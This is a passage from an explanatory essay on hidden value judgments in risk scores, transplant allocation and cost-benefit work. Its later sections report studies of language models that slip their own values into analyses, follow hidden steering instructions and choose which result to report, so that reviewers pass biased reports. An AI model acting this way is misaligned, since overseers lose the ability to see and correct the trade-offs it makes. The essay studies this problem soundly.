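| Serious offenders caught | 29.9% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| False alarms per missed case | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Forecasts correct, all risk levels | 60.5% | 60.0% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell as the department accepted more false alarms to catch more serious offenders. Ranking the versions by accuracy would have favored the first, which caught the fewest serious offenders. The model also performed worse on the 2001 cases than on the data used to build it, on which the 2011 version appeared to catch 61% of serious offenders.

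A list of the model's inputs would tell an overseer little about how it worked. Officials asked for three weak predictors to be included, among them past charges for sexual offences, because they thought the model would be politically hard to defend without them. The earlier murder model used race, and removing it would have increased forecasting error by 2%. Berk and colleagues said that the citizens of Philadelphia or their leaders could choose to accept the extra error for greater legitimacy. The later models left race out, but the 2011 version used the offender's home zip code, which can partly indicate race in a segregated city.

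Barnes and Hyatt's report to the US Department of Justice contained much of this. Yet when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) asked about the tool, the probation department declined to release details of how it worked. The department's head said that staff assessed the tool every year and that it was performing as expected. Berk, who had helped create the tool, objected to the secrecy and said there was "nothing to hide".

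### Spending in place of illness

A model can accurately predict the outcome it was built to predict and still direct help to the wrong people. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complicated health problems, and many use a commercial algorithm to choose whom to enrol. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care.

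Researchers compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients against signs of how ill they were. The programme automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment. Doctors had a say in enrolling those from the 55th to the 96th percentile, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

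The algorithm predicted costs fairly accurately, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose two people have the same four illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and receives care costing $12,000 a year, while the other can't take time off work for appointments and receives care costing $8,000. A perfect forecast of spending would rank the first patient higher, even though the second may need the programme more.

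To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also tried models that predicted other outcomes. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they then offered health organisations free help to remove such bias from their algorithms.

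Cost was an understandable choice. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it summarises a person's health needs very efficiently and is available in many data sets. The programmes also aim partly to save money. Predicted cost would be closer to the right target for an insurer that cared only about savings, though the costs that extra care could prevent would be a better one. A programme meant to help the sickest needs a measure of sickness, and choosing one involves further value judgments. Counting chronic illnesses, for example, gives well-controlled asthma the same weight as kidney failure.

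The outcome that a score predicts can also be a decision by the agency that uses it. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Much abuse is never discovered, so the designers could not train a model on abuse itself. They predicted whether officials would remove the child from home within two years. Removal is serious and well recorded, but it depends on the judgment of caseworkers and courts as well as on the danger to the child. If caseworkers had removed children too readily from poor families, a model that predicted removal accurately would give those families higher scores.

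The county converted the predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and grouped them into bands. Staff had to investigate cases in the highest band unless a supervisor overrode the requirement. The cut-off for that band is a value parameter, because lowering it would lead officials to find more children in danger and also to question more parents who had done nothing wrong.

### Five years of survival

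The number of false alarms also depends on how long the researchers track people. Of the people in the 2001 Philadelphia cases whom the latest model flagged as high risk, 21% faced a new serious charge within two years and 45% within eight. The share of flags that counted as false alarms therefore fell from 79% to 55%.

In liver transplantation, the time horizon affects who gets an organ. Before 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a donor's location determined which British hospital received the liver, and the hospital chose among its patients by need. Since March 2018 a national scheme has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021 by the agency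 that runs it, defines the score as

expected survival over five years with the transplant − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

A statistical model estimates each term from the patient's age, blood tests and other details. Neither term can exceed five years, or about 1,826 days, so a patient who would live for 30 years after a transplant gets no more credit than one who would live for five.

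The effect of this limit is easiest to see with two invented patients. The older one would live for one year without a transplant and ten years with it, and the younger one for three years without it and 25 with it:

| Years counted | Gain for older patient | Gain for younger patient | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Older |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | Older |
| 20 | 9 | 17 | Younger |
| No limit | 9 | 22 | Younger |

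The switching value is 12 years, at which both patients gain nine. The medical predictions are the same in every row.

Real scores show a similar pattern. Researchers used the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, along with some synthetic data, to calculate the scores they would get. The median results, in days, were:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
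| Expected survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Expected survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Because the score counts only five years of survival, older and younger patients appear to do almost equally well after a transplant, so nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from expected survival without one. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to meet the usual minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become extremely ill first. The American and continental European schemes that the researchers compared favoured neither age group.

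The five-year limit can't explain the whole difference. Standard measures of liver disease were the same in both age groups, yet the model predicted that younger patients would survive more than three times as long without a transplant. This factual prediction could be wrong. Hospitals had usually given livers to the patients most at risk, who then dropped out of the waiting-list data, so the statisticians had to correct for their absence. Extending the five-year limit would not fix an error in the prediction.

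Supporters of the scheme can point out that after it began, more livers went to older patients, death rates became equal across age groups and fewer people died in their first months on the list. If the aim is to prevent the deaths that would happen soonest, a short horizon is reasonable. A lifetime horizon would require forecasts decades ahead and might leave older patients with few livers. Evidence is limited even for a five-year horizon, because few patients are still waiting after two years. For the 2021 update, the agency's working group replaced the survival curve from its own data with a simulated one based on other registries and clinical judgment.

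But the horizon still has to be justified as a value judgment. When NICE assesses a drug at its standard discount rate, a year of health gained 20 years from now counts for about half as much as one gained today. The liver score, which applies to patients of the same health service, gives that later year no weight.

The 2021 update left the five-year limit in place. Before the scheme began, the agency had agreed to update the score regularly to reflect current practice, and later monitoring raised concerns that some groups, such as patients with liver cancer, were getting few offers. The original models treated every new patient as if they had joined the list in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer, and work on the update revealed that predicted survival varied greatly with the year chosen. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that its advisers agreed in spring 2021 to use 2013–2016 instead. Statisticians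 ran 14 simulations and compared deaths and removals from the list, the share of first offers that went to cancer patients, and total years of life. None of these measures would show whether younger or older patients were gaining.

Age has since become a public issue in heart transplants too. The rules placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. In December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families over children waiting five times as long as adults, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Parents can easily understand and oppose a rule that puts children behind adults, but it is much harder to notice that a survival model counts only the first five years.

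### Two kinds of equal treatment

A risk score can treat two groups equally by one standard and unequally by another. One standard, calibration, requires that among people with the same score, the same share go on to offend in both groups. Another, equal error rates, requires that people who will not offend have the same chance of being wrongly flagged in both groups, and that people who will offend have the same chance of being missed.

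Suppose a model labels people high or low risk, and 60% of those it labels high and 20% of those it labels low go on to offend, in both groups. Each group has 1,000 people, but the model labels 500 people high risk in group A and only 200 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 400 | 280 |
| High risk, and offend | 300 | 120 |
| High risk, but don't offend | 200 | 80 |
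| Non-offenders flagged | 33% | 11% |
| Offenders missed | 25% | 57% |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, so the model is calibrated. But people who will not offend are three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The model also misses more offenders in group B, so their potential victims get less protection.

This happens because the groups have different base rates, meaning the shares of people who offend. If p is the base rate and v is the share of flagged people who offend, then

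false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − miss rate).

If v is the same for both groups and p is not, the groups can't have both the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate, except in special cases such as a model that never makes a mistake. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) credits results of this kind to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues. An agency could bring the groups' error rates closer by using a different threshold for each group, but then a flag would mean something different for each group.

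Better statistics can't settle which standard should take priority. There is good reason for a probation officer to want a flag to mean the same thing for everyone, and for a person who has done nothing wrong to object to being more likely to be wrongly flagged. The base rates may also be distorted. The Philadelphia models predicted criminal charges, so if the police charged one group more often for the same behaviour, a score could be perfectly calibrated to charges and still exaggerate that group's offending.

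False alarms and missed cases can harm the same community. Berk and colleagues note that Black Philadelphians were both imprisoned and murdered at far higher rates than white residents. Since most killers are the same race as their victims, fewer false alarms would spare some Black residents needless supervision, but more missed cases could put others in greater danger.

### Scarce places and purchased scores

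How an agency turns scores into decisions matters as much as the scores. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two common methods. An agency can rank people by need and help those at the top until the money runs out, or it can reserve a fixed share of places for each category. They prove that under strict ranking, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as places become scarce, even if the agency treats everyone in the same category alike.

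For example, 100 homeless people apply for housing, 50 from group X and 50 from group Y. The 20 people in the most urgent category include 18 from X and 2 from Y. The next 20 include 12 from X and 8 from Y, and the other 60 include 20 from X and 40 from Y. If the agency ranks the categories and draws lots when it can't house everyone in one, the chances of getting a home are:

| Homes available | Group X | Group Y | Ratio |
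|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| 40 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| 20 | 36% | 4% | 9 |

When the number of homes falls from 40 to 20, the gap between the groups narrows from 40 to 32 percentage points, but the ratio triples. Readers who saw only the gap might conclude that inequality had fallen.

If the agency instead reserved 50%, 30% and 20% of homes for the three categories, the ratio would be about 2.3 with either 40 or 20 homes. But with 20 homes, half the people in the most urgent category would get no home while some in the least urgent category got one. Whether that is fairer depends partly on how well the categories measure need. Strict ranking works as intended if group X really is in more danger, but if the categories reflect past spending or past contact with officials, budget cuts magnify the error.

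Agencies that buy a score may be unable to check the value judgments in it. McConvey and colleagues studied the software that colleges use to identify students at risk of dropping out. The vendor usually decides what to predict and which data to use, and the college sees only the probabilities. The researchers built their own model from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario and tested six ways to make its results fairer without changing the model. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two adjustments favoured groups that were already doing well, because these methods used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

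McConvey and colleagues call the result "fairness theatre" because the measures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse. The evidence comes from one college and simulated restrictions, so other systems may behave differently. The researchers also raise a more basic problem that no adjustment to the scores could fix: a student's chance of dropping out is a poor guide to whether an adviser could help. A college that wanted to predict who would benefit from advice would have to persuade the vendor to build a different model.

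## Language models that supply the estimate

A college that buys a dropout score can at least ask the vendor what the score predicts, because the vendor decided that once and the same formula applies to every student. A large language model, a program that writes prose and computer code on request after training on huge amounts of text, has no such formula. When an official asks one to assess a flood defence, it may select the data, the harms to count, the money value of a life and the discount rate, then write the code and draft the conclusions. It may make different selections when another official asks about a similar flood defence the next day.

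NICE's manual and BenMAP's list of default prices let outsiders look up most of the value parameters before an analysis begins. When a language model supplies the estimate, there may be nowhere to look them up in advance. The settings exist only in each finished report, and some only in the report's code.

People already use language models for parts of this work. In *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.0 to try to rebuild a published economic model of the antidepressant venlafaxine as working code. Some of the researchers work for the drug company Viatris. The published article supplied the original assumptions, but they wanted others to be able to adapt the model to local conditions, which means choosing new comparison treatments, costs and health weights. Other software lets doctors build a prediction model by describing what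 they want in ordinary language, and the language model has to fill in whatever the doctor leaves out.

### An analysis with no errors in it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them would want. In decision support, the problem is that an overseer can check a model's arithmetic and sources, find nothing wrong, and still approve a trade-off they would reject if they noticed it.

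In the earlier choice between two flood plans, A beats B only if a life is worth more than £10m. Suppose the minister would value a life at £8m if asked, which favours B. A language model enters £12m, cites a real study for the figure, multiplies correctly and recommends A. An auditor who checks every citation and reruns the code will confirm the report, because neither check compares the £12m with the minister's own value.

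The recommendation depends on the evidence E, the value parameters V and the calculation f:

recommendation = f(E, V)

The auditor has checked E and f. If V_M is the model's set of values and V_O is the overseer's, the problem exists when f(E, V_M) differs from f(E, V_O) and the overseer can't tell. This can happen without a factual mistake or any attempt to deceive. Not every difference in values causes it, because a minister who valued a life at £11m would also choose A.

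The £12m could have entered the report in several ways. It may be an unnoticed default, a plausible figure that the model took from its training or a search because nobody specified a value. It may reflect a learned preference, which here means only that training has made the model's answers consistently favour one kind of outcome, whether or not anyone intended that. Or someone may have steered the model deliberately, for instance by putting a high value of life in the standing instructions an organisation gives it, which readers of the report usually never see. The minister could see the same page in each case, though a more detailed request would probably fix a default more easily than a learned preference.

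### Choices that the request leaves open

The best evidence on defaults comes from an experiment on risk scores. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. The code was meant to estimate someone's risk if officials did *not* intervene. This is difficult because officials had already intervened in many of the past cases, and their help may have worked.

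Suppose 100 children look alike in the records. Officials investigated 80 of them, and 8 of those later came to harm. They left the other 20 alone, and 8 of those came to harm. A model fitted to all 100 gives such a child a risk of 16%. A model fitted only to the 20 gives 40%, which is the better guide to what happens if nobody investigates. If the threshold for investigating is 25%, the first model's estimate leads to a recommendation to leave the next such child alone, because investigations had protected children like them.

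Using only the untreated cases is one correct solution, provided that the records contain everything relevant that influenced the officials' decisions. That is a strong assumption in child welfare, where the person answering the phone may hear something that never reaches the database. But Zhang and Coston were testing whether the models would write code that solved the problem under this assumption. The share of responses that did was:

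| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Target, assumption and method all specified | 99–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |

The models could write the right code, so the failures came mostly from what the request didn't specify. The newer models usually needed only a simple description of how past decisions had affected the outcomes.

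With no guidance, 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses mentioned in the text that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not account for this or did so inadequately. One response from GPT-6 Astra stated that its predictions described risk under past screening practices, not risk without services. A careful statistician would notice that caveat, but a manager who wanted a list of children to investigate might well overlook it.

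Defaults can also vary from one run to the next. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on data analysis and found that the output differed even between runs with the same settings. A checklist of known choices would catch only part of this variation. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on tracking such choices, reports that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered in an earlier study of AI analysts fell outside a fixed list of categories, and that at least one of these decisions changed the conclusion.

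These experiments mostly concern statistics. A finance ministry would have more direct use for a count of the discount rates and values of life that current models enter when an official asks for a cost-benefit analysis.

### Who gets the kidney

A language model's learned preferences are easier to study when the model is given every option and only has to weigh them. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, and compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies. The newest model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the results may not hold for newer models.

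In one experiment the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. The models' choices mostly matched people's in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They often differed from people's on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with *fewer* of them. The models' answers also varied much less. People chose the less popular patient in a pair in 17.3% of their answers, while the models, which each answered every question 60 times, did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs.

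Another experiment used eight types of patient, who were aged 30 or 70, drank rarely or frequently, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally put age first, but might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank frequently and had cancer in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. No combination of other attributes changed these models' choices.

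Such rigid rules matter most in hard cases. When one patient was better on every attribute, people and models nearly always agreed. When the attributes conflicted, most of the models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more to how long someone had waited. Neither priority is obviously wrong. The British liver score also favours years gained over waiting time, but an agency adopted that rule after consultation. Developers probably never decided that a language model should rank kidney patients by how much they drink.

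Dickerson and colleagues then let the models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did, even when it was worded differently, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney". A doctor who saw only a firm recommendation would not learn from it that people disagree about the case. The scenarios leave out blood type, distance and everything else that real allocation depends on, and most of the human participants came from rich Western countries, so the results are weak evidence of how a hospital system would perform. They do show that the models applied consistent weights, which nobody is known to have chosen.

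### Exchange rates from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure a model's preferences over a much wider range of outcomes, including deaths in different countries. They asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, drawing the pairs from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot", and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

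From these frequencies they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and with the square root equal to 1, a gap of 2.3 gives about 99%. If one set of utilities predicts most of the choices, the choices are coherent. Coherence rose with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples went in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

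To compare lives, they varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the pair of numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as N American lives when ln(N) = 2.3, so N is about 10. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They note that a direct question to such a model may produce a denial of any preference between countries.

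A large exchange rate can come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of people saved, which would be different faults in an analyst. For example, if a were 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in b would produce a rate of about 100 to 1, although the model's choice between one Japanese and one American life would be just as lopsided as before.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for an implicit discount rate by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, 1 / (1 + kt), better than the constant yearly rate that governments normally use. If k is 0.07, the curve matches a constant rate of 7% after one year. After 50 years, a benefit keeps 22% of its value under the curve but only 3% under the constant rate. The same curve may not appear when a model writes a flood appraisal,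 because the model can look up the official rate. But if the request named no rate, the model's choice could have a large effect on the result.

### Changing the answer format

The finding about lives depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. A four-point scale forced the model to favour one country in each pair, and its answers again produced an uneven ranking. When a five-point scale offered "No preference" as the middle option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question, and that reading them as deep biases may mistake an effect of the test for a property of the model.

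They also found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, changed the responses of all five models they tested. The changes were often larger than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues' question about which state of the world is preferable is also ambiguous, because it could be read as asking which news would be more welcome rather than whom to save.

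Their method answers part of the criticism. Because they asked each question in both orders, an indifferent model that always replied "A" would score 50%, so indifference alone can't produce a consistent ranking of countries. Khan and colleagues' own four-point test found a ranking too. Both results can be true, because GPT-4o treated countries equally when it could but leaned towards some when it had to choose. A neutral option doesn't always remove a preference, though, as the kidney experiments showed. Budgets often force a choice, so GPT-4o's leaning might matter to a charity that asked a model to rank its projects. But a real request would contain far more detail about costs and needs, and any of it could outweigh a leaning this fragile.

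Newer models still give coherent answers to forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then tested whether these preferences affected the models' work. Each model wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who could not see the prize picked the work written for the preferred outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Work written after a plain appeal for greater effort won 77% of the time.

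This is good evidence against the idea that models work harder for the outcomes they rank highly. It is weaker evidence about decision support, where the worry is that a model's preferences affect its advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' advice on donations matched their measured preferences, even though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

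### Advice on a water tax

Coherent answers can still imply values far from those of the public. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey that had asked American households whether they would vote for cleaner rivers at a given yearly tax. Each model had to advise a family of four on how to vote, at taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years.

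The older models failed basic tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 answers of the first round, including at $3,000 a year for a family earning $75,000. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved much more sensibly. Their support fell as the tax rose, and they put a higher value on cleaning up a larger area or the family's own watershed. Yet the amounts were several times what people had been willing to pay. For a family earning $75,000, the estimated yearly values of improving the local watershed were:

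| Improvement | People surveyed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area improves by one level | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
| Every area reaches at least the third-best level | $217 | $1,220 | $1,184 |
| Every area reaches at least the second-best level | $492 | $1,808 | $3,156 |

A programme costing each household $800 a year would fail a cost-benefit test in every row using the survey's values and pass in every row using either model's values. An overseer who tested the models for consistency would find few problems.

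The models' values also rose faster with income than people's do. A 10% rise in income increased the models' values by roughly 10% to 22%, while surveys of people usually find an increase well below 10%. An agency that took its values from such a model would therefore give more weight to rivers near rich households than if it used the public's survey answers.

People may undervalue rivers, so the human figures can't be treated as the correct answer, and Alexander and Kling stress that coherence doesn't show that the models are right either. The comparison is also approximate, because the survey averaged over watersheds of different sizes. But a government that meant to use the public's willingness to pay would be using something else if it relied on the models' estimates.

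The format of the question affected the results here too. When the researchers asked older models for a maximum tax instead of a vote, Claude Haiku 4.5 typically gave figures between $575 and $1,650, far below the $3,000 it had endorsed every time. Letting it reason before answering multiplied its figures by 2.8. Studies of private purchases have found similar problems. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) used models' travel advice to infer what they would pay for features of a trip, and found that the amounts differed systematically from human benchmarks. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether models' average judgments about priced offers fit a single stable scale of value in dollars, and found that they did not.

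### Steering an AI analyst

Deliberate steering has the clearest experimental support, because researchers can change one instruction while keeping everything else the same. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, one of them about whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Every analyst received the same data, hypothesis and definition of the quantity to estimate. The instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging the analyst to hunt for support.

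An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The analyses that passed still reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most eager instruction than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so most of the shift came from telling the model to look for a particular answer.

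Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could be enough to change the estimate a language model reports. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph expressing a view, for example that immigration does or does not weaken support for the welfare state, and told it to analyse survey data rigorously. In each run, Claude fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. Runs with opposing views started with almost the same results, but the gap between them grew as Claude tried more models, and grew again when it chose which one to report. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap appeared even when the data had been shuffled so that immigration had no real relation to welfare attitudes.

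The experimental results are mixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave two programming tools, Claude Code and Codex, an anti-immigration view and a similar dataset. The tools changed their methods, but their average estimates and final verdicts did not shift. Each of Miao and colleagues' runs had 100 chances to find a favorable result, which may partly explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that an instruction to find support has a large effect and a stated belief sometimes does.

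Each of Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A lobby group could commission 100 of them for $168 and publish the one it liked best, and every figure in that analysis could be correct.

Steering can also be legitimate. A finance ministry steers a model when it tells the model to use its official discount rate, and so does a developer who trains a model to follow public opinion. Dickerson and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-3-14B, on 3,960 human decisions about kidney allocation, which raised its agreement with people's choices from 58% to 77%. Training was less effective at reproducing people's doubt. The retrained models did flip coins, but mostly in cases where the human had made a choice, and they missed most of the cases where the human had flipped one.

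### What a reviewer can catch

Ordinary review mostly looks for errors. In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40, 78% were passed by a majority of human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields. Reports on both sides of each question passed. Each report could be a defensible analysis on its own, so the reviewers were not careless to pass it. The bias lay in which defensible analysis the model had chosen, and the reviewers saw only that one.

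An expert working with the model may do no better. Zhang and Coston describe a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which each analyst worked with an AI agent that had randomly assigned instructions to favour certain options. The analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices about what outcome to measure, whom to include, what to compare and how to weight the data, and in 92% of choices about the outcome alone. Perhaps many of them had no strong view. But because the preferences were random, some of those analysts would have measured a different outcome if the agent's instructions had been different, and readers of their reports could not have known.

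## Can an estimate be kept free of value judgments?

Most analysts accept that they should report the evidence and leave the value judgments to whoever decides. An analyst hired to find support for one side breaks this rule, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether anyone can fully follow it. Their debate is mainly about inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

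Suppose a county uses software to classify cracks in steel bridges as deep or shallow from photographs. The software compares each new photo with photos from past inspections. For one crack, it finds 200 similar photos, of which inspectors recorded 10 as showing deep cracks, 170 as shallow and 20 as unclear. The software counts unclear cracks as shallow, so it puts the chance of a deep crack at 10 in 200, or 5%, and labels the crack "shallow".

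### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So accepting a hypothesis means deciding that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

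Rudner compared two claims, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would want much stronger evidence for the claim about the drug, because a mistake could kill people. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

Earlier writers had pointed out that scientists' values affect which problems they study. Rudner thought this argument was weak, because a critic can reply that scientists choose a problem before the science starts. It is harder to say that accepting a hypothesis comes before the science. Statisticians, for example, have to choose a significance level, which limits how often they will report an effect when there is none. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists three common levels and says there is "nothing sacred" about them.

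The bridge software accepts a hypothesis when it labels the crack "shallow" despite a 5% chance that the crack is deep. That risk might be acceptable for a bridge on a farm track but not for one that carries school buses. The software gives both the same label, so whoever programmed it decided how much risk is acceptable without knowing who would use the bridge.

### Reporting a probability instead

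Most critics attack Rudner's first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is instead of accepting any, and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence that the batch is safe might be strong enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the claim that the batch is safe, that decision will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the vet and the doctor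 can each weigh it against their own risks.

For the bridge, this means reporting 5% instead of "shallow". A highway authority might close a busy bridge at 3%, a town might close a quieter one at 10%, and a farmer might close a private one at 30%. Each threshold depends on how much worse the owner considers a collapse than a needless closure. At 5%, only the highway authority would close its bridge.

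Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, and so has made another value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he called the objection one of the most serious against his view. He also admitted that his proposal would be hard to put into practice and did not resemble ordinary science. Textbooks on electricity, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

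A person can be 5% confident of something without holding any further belief about that 5%, so Rudner's reply isn't decisive as a point about belief. It has more force when someone has to write a report, because the engineer must at some point stop checking and enter a figure, and whether another day of checking is worthwhile depends on what could go wrong. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

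### Leaving it to scientific standards

The American philosopher Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses but can do so without consulting their own morals or politics. Audi (1982) describes his 1960 argument in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. Someone has to set a minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis, but it need not reflect the values of the investigator or the investigator's employer. A scientist committed to the accepted rules of inference does not have to make any further value judgments.

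Levi later worked out such a rule, which Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. The investigator lists k possible answers to a question and rejects every answer whose probability is below

b / k,

where b is a number from 0 to 1 that Levi called boldness. A bold investigator accepts a greater risk of error to get a more informative answer. The crack has two possible answers, deep and shallow, so with b at 0.2 the cut-off is 10%. At a probability of 5%, the engineer rejects "deep" and accepts "shallow". At 15% the engineer could reject neither answer and would suspend judgment.

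Boldness is a parameter that reflects the value placed on truth and information, not on safety or money. This makes sense if accepting a claim is separate from acting on it. Audi points out that a scientist can accept that a drug is not toxic and still refuse to support its general use until there is more evidence. Similarly, an engineer could record the crack as "shallow" in a research database while the highway authority closed the bridge.

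Decision support systems often remove that separation. If the county keeps open every bridge that the software labels "shallow", the cut-off of 10% becomes its safety policy. Setting boldness at 0.2 for everyone would stop engineers from choosing a convenient value, but it would also treat the busy bridge and the farm bridge alike. The result also depends on how the engineer frames the question, since sorting cracks into four depth bands instead of two would halve the cut-off to 5%.

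### Choices that come before the probability

Jeffrey and Levi start from evidence that someone has already collected and classified. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that researchers take inductive risks well before that point. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for cancer. Regulators relied heavily on the study's liver results for female rats.

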